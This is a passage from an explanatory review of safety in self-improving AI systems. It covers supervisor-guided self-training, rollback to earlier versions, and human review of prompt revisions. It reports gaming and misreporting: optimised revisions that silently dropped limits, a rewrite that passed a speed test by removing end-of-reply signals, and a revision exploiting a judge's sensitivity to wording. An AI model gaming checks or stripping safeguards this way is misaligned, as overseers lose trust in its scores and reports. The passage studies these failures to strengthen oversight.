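*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor to systems in which a model generates its own tasks and trains on the results. The supervisor is a separate language model that comments on errors and safety risks at each stage without supplying solutions. The system merges these comments into the prompts for the next round. Because the model's weights also change, the paper's results don't measure the effect of the prompt alone.

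The largest improvement in resistance to reward hacking came with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Successful attacks | Resistance to reward hacking | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 19.2% | 61.0% | 61.2 | 39.2 |
| Self-training | 12.8% | 34.1% | 65.5 | 44.7 |
| Self-training with a fixed safety prompt | 11.2% | 43.9% | 65.3 | 44.8 |
| Self-training with ANCHOR | 7.9% | 73.2% | 64.6 | 44.9 |

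Across six models and five measures, ANCHOR beat the fixed prompt in 25 of 30 comparisons, which shows that the supervisor's changing comments did more than safety instructions alone. Many of the gains were small, though. With one 7-billion-parameter model, 19.1% of attacks succeeded under ANCHOR, against 19.6% with the fixed prompt.

Supervision lengthened a training step by at most 16% in the five models with timing results. Reviewing 30% to 40% of the material brought most of the benefit. Comments on test results mattered most; removing them worsened performance by an average of 14.3%. ANCHOR does not test a new prompt against the old one before using it, so a mistaken comment could do harm in the next round.

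### When the previous version is also unsafe

Rolling back helps only if the restored version still works. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using code that checks permissions. Some revised programs saved time by storing and reusing permission decisions. They passed every test until the researchers introduced a way to withdraw permission that the stored decisions didn't reflect.

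In 22 of 48 runs, the loop kept choosing an unsafe program because of that program's old score, although the archive always contained a correct program. Rescoring the archive under the new rules made all 48 choices correct on the original tests, but three were still unsafe on separate tests.

Rejecting every bad proposal can also leave a bad program running. In 14 matched trials, the current program and both proposed replacements were faulty. The usual rule kept the current program, which remained unsafe in all 14 trials, while returning to the original restored safety in all of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend restoring only a version that passes the current tests, and pausing if no version passes. In their main study, programs chosen this way still cost over 43% less to run than the original, not counting the cost of testing.

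The shop would have the same problem if it shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14. An old prompt with an excellent score might then give customers the wrong deadline. Restoring a prompt also can't recover refunds the agent has already paid. Wei and colleagues make this general point about rollback and recommend authorization and spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

### What a human reviewer needs to see

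Human approval works best when a revision stays separate from the live agent until someone accepts it. In *L3M* (2026), a meta-agent's proposed change to another agent's instructions stays in a separate copy, the meta-agent's own branch. *L3M* also recommends that someone other than the optimizer control the evaluation criteria. There is little direct evidence on how often human reviewers catch bad revisions, but other failures suggest what they should look for.

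A reviewer needs the full old and new text of a revision to notice deletions that a summary and score can leave out. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a run in which a judge approved 18 of 26 harness revisions. One approved revision turned on a self-check that had no instructions, so the check did nothing. Another silently removed a limit of 20 identical calls.

Inspection also exposed problems in *SEIS* (2026), where agents rewrote the software that runs a language model. One early version removed the signal that ends a reply but still passed the speed test, because the test used replies of fixed length. The paper concludes that people or agents must inspect the code as well as the scores.

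The reviewer should also see which cases the change fixed and which it broke, with their traces. This information doesn't guarantee a better prompt. In an exploratory test in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, a meta-agent changed the result on 3.1 examples per round when it received this kind of report and 5.2 when it didn't, but test accuracy fell by more than five points either way.

The order of the instructions matters too. Four of Wahi's contract cases timed out because the prompt told an agent without tools to read a file. An exception placed below that instruction fixed two. Moving the exception to the top and stating that it took priority fixed all four. A reviewer who saw only the added sentence could not have predicted how many cases it would fix.

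The reviewer also needs to know where a rule came from. A 12-month limit on contracts may be company policy, or the meta-agent may have guessed it from three failed cases, and the wording could be identical either way. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the test set.

A person should be able to read every patch in a loop like Wahi's, which ran about fifty rounds over several months with only a few edits in each. A system that revises thousands of prompts a day would need to reserve human review for the riskiest changes, such as those affecting refunds.

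### Faults that get past all of these checks

A wrong label, like the one that led to the deletion of Wahi's tax rules, can distort both the search and the held-out tests. The Teacher or a human reviewer might object to such a deletion, but PROCTOR has no mechanical check for it.

The judge can cause the same problem. Wahi lists three kinds of failure that PROCTOR's mechanical checks can't address, including confusing minor faults with serious ones and rejecting a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference. The vocabulary revision exploited the judge's sensitivity to wording, so a similar revision could pass the mechanical checks and raise the score again.

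Comparisons with an earlier version also miss faults that were there from the start, such as promising refunds too readily. A requirement that nobody tests can disappear without lowering any score. Besides the automatic check for order lookups, the shop will need staff to read a random sample of real conversations, because they may notice problems nobody thought to test for.
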